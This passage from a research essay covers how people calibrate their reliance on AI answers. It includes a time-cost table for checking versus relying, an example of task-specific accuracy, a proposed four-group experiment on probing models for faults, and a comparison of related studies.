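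People who judge each answer separately can check only the answers they doubt. Whether this saves time depends on how well they tell right answers from wrong ones and how often the model is wrong. The next table gives the total time in minutes for 100 answers, assuming that a check takes 5 minutes and an uncorrected error takes 20. It compares two people who each doubt 20% of the right answers. One doubts 40% of the wrong answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.60, about what people achieved with ordinary explanations. The other doubts 58% of the wrong answers, which gives 0.69, about the best result with matched wording.

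| Wrong answers in 100 | Rely on all | Check all | Check doubted answers, AUROC 0.60 | Check doubted answers, AUROC 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 500 | 230 | 203 |
| 25 | 500 | 500 | 425 | 358 |
| 40 | 800 | 500 | 620 | 512 |

When the model is wrong a quarter of the time, even a weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is useful. When it is wrong 10% of the time, both people would do slightly better to accept every answer, and when it is wrong 40% of the time, they would do better to check every answer. These results would change if they doubted more or fewer answers. Knowing roughly how often the model fails would help these two people more than their ability to spot particular failures, except when accepting everything and checking everything are about equally good.

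That knowledge has to be about the kind of task at hand. Suppose a model is right on 95% of cooking questions and 50% of tax questions, and a person asks twice as many about cooking as about tax. The model is then right 80% of the time overall. Someone who expects 80% accuracy on every question is perfectly calibrated overall, but their estimate is 15 points too low for cooking and 30 points too high for tax. With the same costs as before, they would accept all the tax answers when they should check every one.

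An overall rating of the model may be accurate enough for deciding whether to pay for a subscription. To decide what to use the model for, people need to estimate how well it does each kind of task. To act on high-stakes advice they can't check, they need to judge that particular answer, and people in the Steyvers study were worst at this kind of judgement.

### The missing experiment

None of the evidence so far shows whether probing gives people any of these abilities. The same random assignment that would show why trust rises after probing could also test this, with guided probing as a fourth group:

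| Group | What people do for half an hour |
|---|---|
| Guided probing | Look for faults, with examples, a comparison tool and a worksheet |
| Free probing | Look for faults in their own way |
| Ordinary use | Use the model for everyday tasks |
| No contact | Do something unrelated |

The researchers would tell everyone which subjects the later test would cover, so that the probers could explore the model on those subjects. Each person would then receive new questions with known answers. They would estimate the chance that the model answers each question correctly, then read its answer and estimate again. Finally, they would choose whether to rely on the answer or check it for a small penalty, and they would lose points for any wrong answer they relied on.

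The first estimates would show whether people had learned which kinds of question the model finds hard, and the second whether they could judge individual answers. The points would show whether either ability led to better decisions. Researchers could compare each person's score with what they would have earned by always relying on the model or always checking its answers. If the guided group made better estimates than the free group but earned no more points, guidance would have improved their judgement of the model but not their decisions about when to rely on it. If both groups did no better than the ordinary users, looking for faults would have had no benefit over simply using the model.

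Several studies contain parts of this design:

| Study | Comparison group | People question the model themselves | Known answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Reliance |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Accuracy with the AI's help |
| Stringham and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Predictions of failure |
| Yazan and colleagues | Yes, for the chatbot's tone | Optional | Yes | Agreement and checking |
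| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Yes | Yes | No | Change in beliefs and trust |

None of these studies trains people to probe a model and then tests how much they rely on it for new questions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study that comes close, by Puppart and Aru (2025), in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. A lesson differs from practice in questioning a model, but the result is a reason not to assume that training will carry over to decisions.

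The experiment would need to be large. The manipulation study planned for at least 130 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.35, which would mean 520 for four groups. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 per group, or 2,800 in all, to detect effects as small as 0.15. Comparing a reliable model with an unreliable one as well would require even more people.

A test limited to questions with known answers would exclude disputes about whether a reply is demeaning, but it could still include bias. Researchers could send the chatbot the salary question thousands of times under different names, measure the average difference in its advice, and ask participants to predict that difference. Nadia's prediction could then be checked against the measured difference, which she could not have learned from any single reply.
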